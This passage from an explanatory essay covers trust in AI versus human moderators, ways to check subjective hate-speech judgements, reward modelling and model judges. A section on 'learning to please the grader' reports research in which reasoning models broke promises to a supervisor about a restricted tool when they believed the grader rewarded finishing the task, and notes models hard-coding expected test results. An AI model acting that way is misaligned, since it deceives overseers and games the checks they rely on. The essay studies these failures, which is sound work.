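Suppose a user believes that humans are 10 points better than algorithms and has an extra dislike of algorithms worth 2 points. If *w* is 0.8, the total aversion is 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 points. If *w* is 0.1, it is only 3. Aversion that comes from doubt about a machine's ability should therefore shrink as the machine's work gets easier to check, while aversion that comes from a dislike of dealing with machines should not. Doubt about ability seems to fit the results of Ozanne and colleagues better, because the difference between moderators disappeared when people could easily see that a comment was harassment.

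Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. Each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and earned 50 pence for every correct judgement. Some judged answers to objective questions, which had a mathematical solution, and others judged answers to "subjective" questions about policy, which required judgement under uncertainty. Antoniou attributed the same answers to human economists or AI chatbots, or gave no source. Participants did not favour the answers attributed to humans for either type of question.

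This counts against the idea that subjectivity automatically produces distrust, but the test was limited. Fewer than 70 people judged the answers under each combination of question type and named source, so the test could have missed a small bias. The subjective questions also had correct answers, on which at least 70% of academic economists agreed. They were subjective in that they were hard to work out. Differing values did not cause people to disagree about them, as they may when people judge whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech.

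### Newer evidence on AI advice

Much of the early research asked people about algorithms they had never used. Language models have since become familiar, and average aversion seems to have declined. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people rated AI 0.21 standard deviations lower than the alternative, so a randomly chosen person rating the AI would give a lower rating than one rating the alternative about 56% of the time.

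Aversion to AI was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when researchers asked about performance or competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies. But the decline was an average across many uses of AI, and responses remained more negative in areas such as public safety and transport than in business.

Moral advice is a harder test, because many people think machines are incapable of it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. In a pilot study, ordinary participants, business students and a panel of clergy and academics read advice from Appiah and GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally useful, and chose the AI's advice 57% of the time when they had to pick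 one.

The main experiment randomly divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

The large drop between the first two groups suggests that much of the resistance comes from low expectations of what the AI will write. But part of the drop may come from a change in the question. The researchers asked the first group whose advice they would prefer to receive, and the others which advice was more useful. Someone may find the machine's advice more useful and still prefer to hear from a person.

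The difference between the last two groups avoids this problem because both answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the sources moved 6.9% of choices towards the human. In Antoniou's model, this shift could come from a dislike of machines or from a remaining belief that the human's advice is better in ways that are hard to see on the page.

Christian Terwiesch gave Knowledge at Wharton a reason for this dislike: "How can a computer that has never been alive relate to the human struggle?" He called the hesitation natural and thought it made the results more remarkable.

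Other experiments confirm that the label matters. *Me vs. the machine?* showed people identical advice from ChatGPT but told some of them that another online worker had written it. Those who knew that it came from ChatGPT considered it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to guess whether a human or a language model had written a moral justification. Participants agreed less with the justifications they attributed to AI, whatever the true source. This result is less conclusive because participants chose the labels themselves, and may have disagreed with a justification first and then supposed that a machine wrote it.

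Participants also tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes a related finding, that people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans (more willing to judge an act by its overall consequences) and trust it less for that reason. They might therefore think that even an accurate system reasons in the wrong way.

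People may follow advice they do not trust. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI, but still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice.

Moderation differs from advice because a user cannot ignore the removal of a post the way a reader can ignore an advice column. Recent findings on moderation are also less favourable to AI. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports a talk by Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School, who described a "trust deficit" in studies since 2022. In his own team's research, people again viewed language models less favourably than human moderators. But the models increased trust when they explained a removal and helped users understand the platform's rules.

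### The missing step in the argument

The argument that machines can't be trusted to judge hate speech because it is subjective needs another premise. Taste in music is subjective too, yet many people let software recommend their next song. The missing premise might be that machines lack the ability, that there is no correct answer, that a machine has no right to decide, or that each case needs individual treatment. The experiments help to show which of these people believe, but a widespread belief may still be false.

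#### Machines lack the ability

The research supports this step best as an account of what people think. Castelo and colleagues found that people expect algorithms to be less effective at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. Molina and Sundar's negative heuristic is the same belief, and the participants who doubted AI's verdicts on ambiguous harassment seem to have held it too.

How well a machine judges hate speech depends on the system and the post, and the subjectivity of the judgement does not by itself mean the machine will do badly. Current language models apply written rules to clear cases far better than the systems of 2019 did, but they still make mistakes on reclaimed slurs and posts whose context is unclear. Users therefore have more reason to doubt an automated verdict on an ambiguous post than on an obvious one.

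The ethical-advice experiments undermine the broad claim that machines cannot produce anything worthwhile on a moral question. They do not prove that the AI's moral judgement was correct, because participants rated the advice for usefulness and had no independent way to check whether it was right. According to Terwiesch, Appiah himself attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Such an average may be adequate for a dilemma about beach chairs, but it is less reassuring for judging hate speech when the average reader does not recognise an insult to a minority.

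#### There is no correct answer

Feerst, the expert quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Automated Content Moderation's Main Problem is Subjectivity, Not Accuracy, Expert Says*, argues that people often mistake problems of subjectivity for problems of accuracy. He says AI cannot resolve disagreement about what counts as hate speech and can only "more efficiently multiply this problem". This concern is serious because a single system can apply one disputed reading to millions of posts, while the judgements of a large group of human moderators would at least vary.

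If subjective questions had no correct answers, human moderators could not answer them correctly either. But people act as though some answers are better than others. They prefer human advisers on dating, for example, and would have no reason to if all dating advice were equally good.

The idea does fit one finding from Castelo and colleagues, that evidence of an algorithm's superior performance convinces people less when a task seems subjective. Someone who thinks nobody can measure good dating advice would naturally dismiss a study that claims to have measured it. But that person might still accept that good advice exists and doubt only that the researchers could recognise it.

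#### A machine has no right to decide

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a moderator's authority. They showed US Facebook users a series of posts, each with a randomly chosen decision, and attributed the decisions to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Because the decisions were random, none of the four could earn a better reputation by making better decisions.

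The researchers expected juries to have the most legitimacy, since they are independent of the platform and represent its users. Instead, participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than both juries and algorithms. Being human and chosen from among the users evidently did not give jurors the same legitimacy as experts. In their comments, participants described algorithms as impartial but often accepted them only on conditions such as human oversight.

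Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* similarly found no general preference for or against AI's moral judgements, and acceptance depended on what the AI and the human had each concluded. Much of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be disagreement with a particular decision. A user who thinks that a platform wrongly deleted her joke will probably still object if she learns that an employee deleted it.

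Users do not necessarily agree with professional moderators more than with AI. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) analysed how 863 registered users judged ten real comments from AOL's website, including hate speech, threats and personal attacks. The users did not know what the site's AI or its professional moderators had decided. Their choices matched the AI's initial decision 65% of the time and the professionals' final decision 54% of the time.

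Much of this gap comes from differences in leniency. Users wanted to leave 66% of the comments up, the AI initially allowed 70%, and the professionals allowed only 50%. If everyone chose at random at those rates, users would match the AI about 56% of the time and the professionals 50% of the time, which accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points. Ten comments are too few to say much about any one category, although the AI and the professionals disagreed on both examples of hate speech. Of the decisions to leave a comment up, 35% came with the explanation that the comment was toxic, but not enough to justify removal. Barnoy warns that a closer match with users does not make the AI more accurate or more legitimate.

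The same caution applies to perceived legitimacy, because people can accept an authority that has no right to rule them and reject one that does. The survey by Pan and colleagues shows which decision-makers Facebook users would accept. That matters to a platform that wants its rules obeyed, but it does not establish who ought to decide.

Objections to machines having the right to decide also do not depend on whether the judgement seems subjective. Swiss participants considered court judgments fairly objective and still wanted people to deliver them. The perceived risk of errors may partly explain this, but it would be reasonable to want a human judge even if errors were rare, because a judge can be held accountable for the sentence. People seem more accepting when the machine only advises. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes two experiments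 in which people acting as jurors deferred to an AI's opinion as readily as to a human judge's, although other studies of criminal trials have found aversion to AI.

Automation may be compatible with some of what people want from an authority. In a review of the research, Katsaros and his co-authors argue that using algorithms does not inherently conflict with users' experience of fair procedure. A platform can give users an explanation and a chance to be heard even if software makes the initial decision. Molina and Sundar's experiment supports this, since people who could add words to the list showed more trust, though adding a few words is a very small share in a decision.

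#### Each case needs individual treatment

According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. They found that people tend to prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task does not require attention to their personal circumstances; otherwise they tend to prefer a human. Patients, for example, may want a doctor to examine a mole even if software identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel their situation is unique.

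Better accuracy would not remove this reason for distrust. It could apply to moderation, since a user may want somebody to consider that she belongs to the group she was joking about, or that she was quoting an insult sent to her. But none of the moderation experiments tested this desire separately, so the evidence for it comes mostly from other fields.

The need for individual treatment is also a questionable reason to insist on human moderators. A contractor with a few seconds per post can give each one little attention, while a language model can read a whole thread if the platform supplies it. One reason to limit individual treatment is that two people who post the same insult in the same circumstances should get the same result. A moderator who responds to how sympathetic each person seems may treat them unequally.

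### Raising trust without earning it

The experiments show that people's trust in a system can change without any change in its trustworthiness, which depends on how well it does its job and whether anyone corrects its mistakes. The sentence about quantifiable data made people more willing to click on an advertisement for a dating algorithm, but it did not improve the algorithm. Reading that other algorithms compose music made people rely more on a stock forecast, although one algorithm's ability to compose music is no evidence that another can predict share prices.

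Castelo and colleagues present these methods as ways to overcome unjustified scepticism. That is reasonable where good evidence shows that the algorithm outperforms people, but without such evidence, the methods persuade people to rely on a system that may be worse than the alternative. Meincke and colleagues similarly warn that their own suggestion, that organisations could let people consider AI advice before learning its source, raises difficult questions about manipulation.

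Letting users take part in moderation can also mislead them. People who add words to a moderation list may trust the system more, but the Kenyan comment shows how badly such a list can fail when a word's meaning changes. Their additions might even make the system worse by causing it to flag more harmless posts that contain those words.

Distrust can be as badly informed as trust. The participants who thought less of advice because it carried ChatGPT's name read the same words as everyone else. Sundar argues that designers should help users calibrate their trust by alerting enthusiasts to a system's limitations and telling sceptics how far humans are involved. Telling sceptics about human involvement helps only if those humans can change the outcome.

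Hate speech detection is particularly easy to present as more objective than it is. A platform could tell users that its system "measures toxicity" and gave their post a score of 0.93. This would make the task sound quantifiable, which is what raised trust in the dating algorithm. But the score only predicts how annotators would judge the post, and its precision does not show whether their judgement would be right.

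## Checking a judgement when there is no agreed answer

Someone who oversees an AI system needs a way to find its mistakes. If a program is supposed to sort a list, she can run it and see whether the list comes out in order. Software can check each step of a formal mathematical proof. But she can check a decision about hate speech only by comparing it with other judgements. When they differ, the system may have made an error, or it may have taken one side of a question that divides informed people, and the difference alone may not show which.

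She can still make five checks, and one sentence from HateCheck shows how they work: "I have so much disdain for these women." The answer key labels it hateful, but Wang and Song found that two of the four models they tested, Hy4 and DeepSeek, did not.

### Agreement with a named panel

The overseer can ask a panel of people to judge the sentence. She should say who they are and which rule they applied, because "90% agreement with humans" means little otherwise. Suppose nine trained reviewers apply HateCheck's definition, which covers abuse directed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one, and seven of them call the sentence hateful. The two models then disagree with the majority, but so do two reviewers, so the models may be dissenting rather than making an error. If all nine reviewers had called it hateful, an error would be much more likely.

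A panel can't reveal a mistake that its members share, such as overlooking an insult none of them knows. Disagreement among the members also limits how well any system can score.

Agreement with a panel is a fair test of a system only if both applied the same rule. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested seven models on four hate speech datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. Supplying the definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 8 of 28 comparisons and significantly reduced it in another 8. CoPE, a model built to follow whatever policy it receives, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definitions. Some of these drops may come from models misapplying the definitions. But a model that follows a definition exactly will also disagree with the labels wherever the annotators did not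 follow it, and agreement scores cannot distinguish between these two causes.

### Changing only the target group

The overseer can also replace "women" with another group and change nothing else. Both Hy4 and DeepSeek classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hateful, but treated the sentence about women differently. Because the definition protects both groups, the overseer can spot this inconsistency without an agreed answer for either sentence.

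If changing the group named in a sentence changes the judgement, the difference needs explaining, but it is not necessarily an error, because the change can also alter the sentence's meaning. "These women" may just be the ordinary way to refer to some people who are women, while "these trans people" draws attention to something the speaker could have left out. A careful reader might therefore be more likely to see an attack on a group in a sentence that uses the second phrase.

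The sentences being compared also have to be identical apart from the group they name. One of the other models, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of that gap disappeared when Wang and Song compared only matching sentences. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

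A model that makes the same mistake about every group will pass a check of whether it treats groups alike. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it, at about the same rate whichever group the quotation attacked.

### Repeating and rewording the question

If a model changes its verdict when nothing relevant has changed, something other than the post and the policy is affecting the result. The simplest way to check for this is to give the model the same post and policy again. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a study of factual claims in hate speech, ran each model three times and reported how often all three labels matched.

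Rewording is a harder test. *Safety-Flag* (2026) paraphrased the instructions given to several small, older models, and separately swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one benchmark, swapping the letters cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 33%. On another, the share of items that Gemma-2-9B should have flagged but missed rose from 6% to 46%.

Stability figures can be misleading when a system flags few posts. Majumdar and colleagues' study of Bluesky's rules found that 95 to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when they varied how much of the policy it received. But if a fuller policy cut the share of flagged posts from 8% to 4%, at least half of the original flags would disappear, even though 96% of decisions could stay the same. Overseers should therefore count changes among the flagged posts separately.

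Stability also doesn't show whether a verdict is right. Hy4 tended to miss both a hateful statement about women and the same statement with altered spelling. If it called the sentence about disdain harmless ten times out of ten, the overseer could rule out chance but not a consistent bias.

### Checking the cited rule

A model can usually cite the part of the policy behind its verdict, and the overseer can look it up. DeepSeek's reason for its verdict on the sentence about disdain was that the sentence "does not include a protected characteristic target". HateCheck's definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, so this reason is wrong under that definition, even if someone could defend the verdict on other grounds. Hy4's reason was that the sentence contained nothing dehumanising, violent or discriminatory, but the definition requires only abuse.

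Sometimes this check supports the model's answer over the answer key. Hy4 missed more statements about immigrants once it had HateCheck's definition, and for 13 of them its stated reason was that the definition does not list immigrants. The definition does omit them, although HateCheck labels the statements hateful.

A good reason can also hide a double standard. With the definition in its prompt, DeepSeek classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against an individual that did not target her for belonging to a protected group. The definition does draw that distinction, so an overseer who read only this explanation might accept it. But DeepSeek labelled the same threat hateful for all six other groups, which she would discover only by changing the group. Even when a model cites a suitable rule consistently, the citation does not prove that the rule produced the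 verdict.

### Which of two models decided better?

People may also disagree about whether a rule supports a decision. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, Bluesky's full policy of 177 rules and asked them to quote the passages that supported their decisions. For each post on which the models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision and, separately, which had found better support in the policy for its own decision. They could also answer "both" or "neither".

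The two researchers' kappa was only 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on which was better supported. One post read "Christ can lick my dirty a**hole. You can too." Gemma labelled it as intolerance because it targeted Christians, and Qwen labelled it as rude because of the language. One researcher accepted both models' decisions and justifications, and the other preferred Gemma's decision and justification.

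People can still agree about moderation. When members of the same team labelled all 4,000 posts in the collection as safe or unsafe, their kappa was 0.813. Posts on which two capable models disagree are likely to be difficult, and four possible answers leave more room for disagreement than two. Many of the disputes were also about how to classify adult content. On posts that one model labelled rude and the other safe, the two researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

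The low kappa is still a problem for an overseer who hopes to use one model to check another and ask a person to settle their disagreements. On these posts, which model was judged right would depend heavily on which person she asked. Both reviewers co-wrote the study and knew the policy well, so people with less training might agree even less.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

Instead of asking for a single verdict, the overseer can ask several narrower questions. For the sentence about disdain, they might be:

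- Does it name a protected group? It does, since it mentions women and the definition lists sex.
- Is the speaker quoting someone else's words? Nothing in the sentence suggests it.
- Does "these women" mean particular people? It may, and the rest of the thread would probably show who they are.
- If so, is contempt for them an attack on them as women? This depends partly on what they did and partly on how much hostility the reader thinks a rule should tolerate.

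Splitting the judgement into separate questions makes it easier to tell a mistake from a disagreement. DeepSeek made a mistake, because it got the first question wrong. A reviewer who answers the first three questions correctly and still finds the sentence acceptable disagrees about the last one.

However, splitting a judgement into smaller questions does not reliably make models more accurate. Paschalides and colleagues had models answer two or three questions per post and combined the answers with a fixed rule. For the HateCheck dataset, the rule counted a post as hateful only if it both targeted people for a protected identity and was abusive. Across the other three datasets, splitting significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and made them worse in 11. Neither of the commercial language models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, improved significantly.

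Splitting a question can make a model miss more hateful posts, partly because errors on each question add up. If a model correctly answers "yes" to each of two questions for 90% of hateful posts, and its errors are independent, it will answer "yes" to both for only 81%. A single bad question can make the result much worse. A small model called Decider caught 76% of HateCheck's hateful sentences when asked directly and 17% when the question was split. Requiring a "yes" to every question helps a model that flags too much. One model had called almost every comment in a dataset hateful, and splitting the question removed 1,255 of its false alarms, nearly all because the model now correctly classed the comments as abusive but not aimed at anyone's identity.

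Some parts of a judgement are also much easier for a model than others. On HateCheck, six small decision models all identified the group a sentence mentioned with an F1 score, averaged over the groups, above 0.92. None scored above 0.70 on identifying whether the hate was aimed at an individual or at a group in general.

Paschalides and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is letting a reviewer see which answer decided the verdict. They warn against using the answers as verified reasons for punishing anyone, because nobody knows which answers are wrong without human labels for each question.

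### Rewards for training assistants

Developers of AI assistants face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Software can check a mathematics result against the known answer and run tests on code. No comparable test can show whether a reply to a grieving person is tactful or whether the assistant should refuse a borderline request.

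For such questions, developers commonly show people two responses and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict the choices, and its scores become the rewards. The usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores should differ by about 0.4 if 60% of people prefer A, and by about 2.2 if 90% do. But developers often keep only the majority's choice, as they do with hate speech labels, and training then pushes the scores apart as if everyone had agreed.

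Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people compared each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Most of the disagreement had little to do with moral values. Length was a factor in roughly 40% of the disputed pairs, and others involved formatting, vague requests or literary taste. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disputed pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. About 5% of disputes were over whether the assistant should have refused.

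Muhumuza and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that reward models would be overconfident on contested cases, as their hate speech classifiers were. The results of Zhang and colleagues support this. One of their reward models predicted ratings on a five-point scale, and the average gap between its ratings for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 when people agreed on the better response and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. The researchers also tried using the size of the gap to identify divisive pairs, but every standard reward model did slightly worse than guessing, including those trained on every annotator's choice.

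A single score per response suits this task poorly, because two responses can have similar scores whether everyone likes them equally or half of people love one and half love the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. These models predicted which response people would prefer just as well as single-score models did. They also identified divisive pairs better than chance, though only modestly, with a ROC AUC of up to 0.65. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the idea further.

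### What averaging leaves out

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no method of combining differing preferences is neutral between values. To see why, suppose 60 people give a blunt reply five points and 40 give it one, while all 100 give a gentler reply three. Averaging favours the blunt reply, 3.4 to 3, although 40 people strongly dislike it and nobody dislikes the gentler one. A developer who wanted to avoid giving anyone a terrible answer would choose the gentler reply.

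Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for acceptable answers that are lost when developers keep only the winning one. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the present country was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts, with three responses per prompt and three people judging each one. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response.

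The 79% figure is not evidence that the answers reflect distinct cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of such differences. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. A reward model also scores every response, so a close runner-up need not disappear as Chua and colleagues describe, although training does favour whatever scores highest.

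*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some annotators had no stable preference and picked an answer because the task required one. If so, keeping every label instead of averaging them would preserve noise along with real dissent.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking the model a different question. For example, they can ask what share of annotators called a joke offensive, which has a factual answer, rather than whether the joke is offensive. Lu and colleagues used such shares to reward a model for reporting divided opinion accurately. But they also wanted it to explain why people might disagree, and they needed another language model to grade the explanations.

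### Language models as judges

Using one model to grade another is now common because it is cheap. Developers often take agreement among several model judges as a sign that the grades are sound. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two judges' scores.

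| What they scored | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained invented material | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether it met the requirements of the task | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the language question, the models agreed with each other as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high. The models were apparently influenced by something that people gave less weight to. Averaging more models does not help here, because it cancels only the errors that judges don't share. On the task requirements, which a judge can verify, the 58% figure rose to 88%.

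*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from earlier studies, that well-prompted models match or exceed the agreement among human annotators even in subjective areas. The difference may come partly from the languages and tasks, and partly from how researchers compare models with people. An average of three people's scores varies less than one person's, so it is easier for a model to agree with the average than for a person to agree with one colleague. When Mukherjee and colleagues made that uneven comparison for the requirements of the task, the models' correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52 and overtook the human figure.

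A model judge can also settle a contested question without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used judging prompt produced a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people, about as often as when people agreed. When people were split over whether an assistant should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer with a cautious policy would score worse under this judge, even though the annotators had not agreed that caution was wrong.

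More detailed grading instructions help only up to a point. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) observe that a word such as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A model told to penalise harmful answers will apply some reading of the word, and a reader cannot tell which from the grade alone.

### Learning to please the grader

Training may also teach a model to pursue the grader's approval rather than the developer's aim. This is hard to detect as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, because the two goals then lead to similar behaviour.

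Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded one style of writing a loop in code while the user, for example, preferred another. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The measure was:

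grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader supposedly prefers it − how often it uses that style when the grader supposedly prefers the alternative

A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the models' responses to other authorities changed much less.

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not finish the task without the tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

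| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, but someone who saw only the 9% would think it was the more honest of the two versions.

These were unreleased versions of an older model, and the trend varied between tests, so the percentages don't show how current assistants behave. The tests covered coding and honesty, not moderation. The invented documents also described a grader for tasks with checkable answers, so the danger is not limited to subjective tasks.

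A model that has learned to satisfy its checks may be harder to correct on subjective tasks. If a model has learned to satisfy a set of programming tests, a developer can write new tests that it has never seen. A moderation model that has learned to predict what a panel will approve would pass a check that measures agreement with that panel. Changing the target group or rewording the policy could expose the problem if the panel had never considered those cases.

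### Ease of checking as the dividing line

One possible objection to separating objective from subjective tasks is that many objective questions are hard to check. Whether a program has a security flaw is a factual question, but passing every available test does not prove that it has none. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models sometimes write the expected test results directly into their code, which earns the reward without solving the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) notes that there is often no single correct rating of code quality. Mukherjee and colleagues classed invented material as subjective, although whether an answer contains a false statement is usually a factual question. People agreed no more about invented material than about acceptable language, probably because invented material is hard to verify.

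Many value judgements, on the other hand, are easy, and Khurana and colleagues consider a single label enough for severe hate speech. Ease of checking and subjectivity therefore vary separately:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Question of fact | Does the program sort this list? | Does the program have an undiscovered security flaw? |
| Value judgement | Is an open call to expel an ethnic group hateful? | Is "I hate boomers" hateful? |

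The columns, which separate easy cases from hard ones, are more useful than the rows for deciding how closely to supervise a system. An overseer can sample the easy cases in both rows and correct clear errors. She has good reason to distrust a high score on the hard cases, whether they concern code or insults.

A break-in shows that the reviewer who called a program secure was mistaken. No later event will show in the same way that a reviewer was mistaken about whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech. Waiting for more evidence won't settle the question, so someone has to decide what the rule covers.

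## Who decides the hard cases

A platform decides on every disputed post, even if only by leaving it up. Large platforms commonly let software act alone on posts that seem clear, send some doubtful ones to human reviewers, and allow users to appeal.

### Automatic action, review and appeal

Meta's software can delete a post, send it to a reviewer or show it to fewer people, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*. A simple system that divides posts between software and people needs two cut-offs. It might leave up posts that score below 0.3, delete those above 0.95 and send the rest to people. Moving the cut-offs closer together saves reviewers' time but leaves more doubtful posts to software.

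Meta lets its technology settle some reports about posts without human review. The company explains that its reviewers used to spend too much time on posts that were harmless or only mildly objectionable.

This arrangement sends people the posts that the software rates as uncertain, which are not always the ones it gets wrong. The Kenyan comment contained a word on Meta's list, so the system had no basis for rating it as uncertain. A score near the middle is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect either gaps in the model's training or real disagreement among people.

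### Predicting where people will disagree

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tried to identify the posts that divide people. They had one small language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, judge each post separately in five roles, which focused on preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression and applying the law. In each role, the model interpreted the post, weighed the relevant considerations and decided whether to keep or remove it.

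The method compares both the verdicts and the written justifications. The verdicts count as agreeing if at least four of the five match, so any disagreement is a three-to-two split. To compare the justifications, a second model converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists, A and B, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

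The researchers averaged this over the ten possible pairs and called the justifications similar if the result was at least 0.72. They chose that threshold using 200 comments they kept out of the final test.

They were most interested in posts where the roles gave similar justifications but reached different verdicts. In these cases the roles seem to have noticed the same things but weighed them differently, as people with different values might.

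The test used 1,000 comments from the collection for which Kennedy and colleagues had developed their severity scale. The collection includes each annotator's answers, so Wawer and Chudziak could measure human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how widely the ratings of a comment varied.

| Justifications | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
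| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

Split verdicts were a more useful warning that people would disagree about a comment than similar justifications were. People disagreed most about comments with both, but among comments with split verdicts, those with similar justifications had only 0.08 more disagreement than those with different ones.

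The researchers then used several methods to pick out the quarter of comments that people had disagreed about most.

| Method | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One role's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Consistency of one role over ten attempts | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| How evenly the five verdicts split | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variation in meaning across ten answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| How much the five justifications differ | 0.68 | 0.51 |
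| Verdicts and justifications combined | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on human disagreement | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The combined method is clearly better than flagging every comment, which would give an F1 score of 0.40, but only modestly better than the simpler methods. It did about as well as a classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement. Results were similar when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 replaced GPT-5.4-Nano.

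The advantage vanished when all five received the same instructions instead of different roles. F1 fell to 0.53 without the role that focused on harm, and to 0.54 without the one that focused on free expression. Whoever writes the roles therefore influences which posts reach a person. If no role accounts for how a community uses a slur, all five may make the same mistake, and the post will not look disputed.

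The method also can't distinguish a conflict of values from missing context. One comment that split the roles was "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The roles concerned with harm and community norms favored removing it, while those concerned with free expression and the law favored keeping it. The split may reflect a conflict between protecting groups and protecting political speech. But it may also reflect missing context, because the comment doesn't identify "these people". If they are the managers of a company, it is not hate speech under any of the usual definitions. Wawer and Chudziak accept that both explanations are possible.

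The volume of posts would limit how a platform could use this. Running five roles on each of the 375 million tweets from the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied would take almost 1.9 billion answers, so a filter that needs less computing would have to come first. The roles also gave different answers on 762 of the 1,000 test comments. They would differ much less often on ordinary posts, but a platform still could not send every disagreement to a person.

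The test involved no moderators, so it does not show that sending these comments to people would produce better decisions. If informed people disagree about a post because the rule is unclear, an ordinary moderator can only choose one interpretation, and the next moderator may choose another. Such a post should go to someone who can clarify the rule.

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

Human review adds little if the reviewer simply accepts the machine's judgement. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias.

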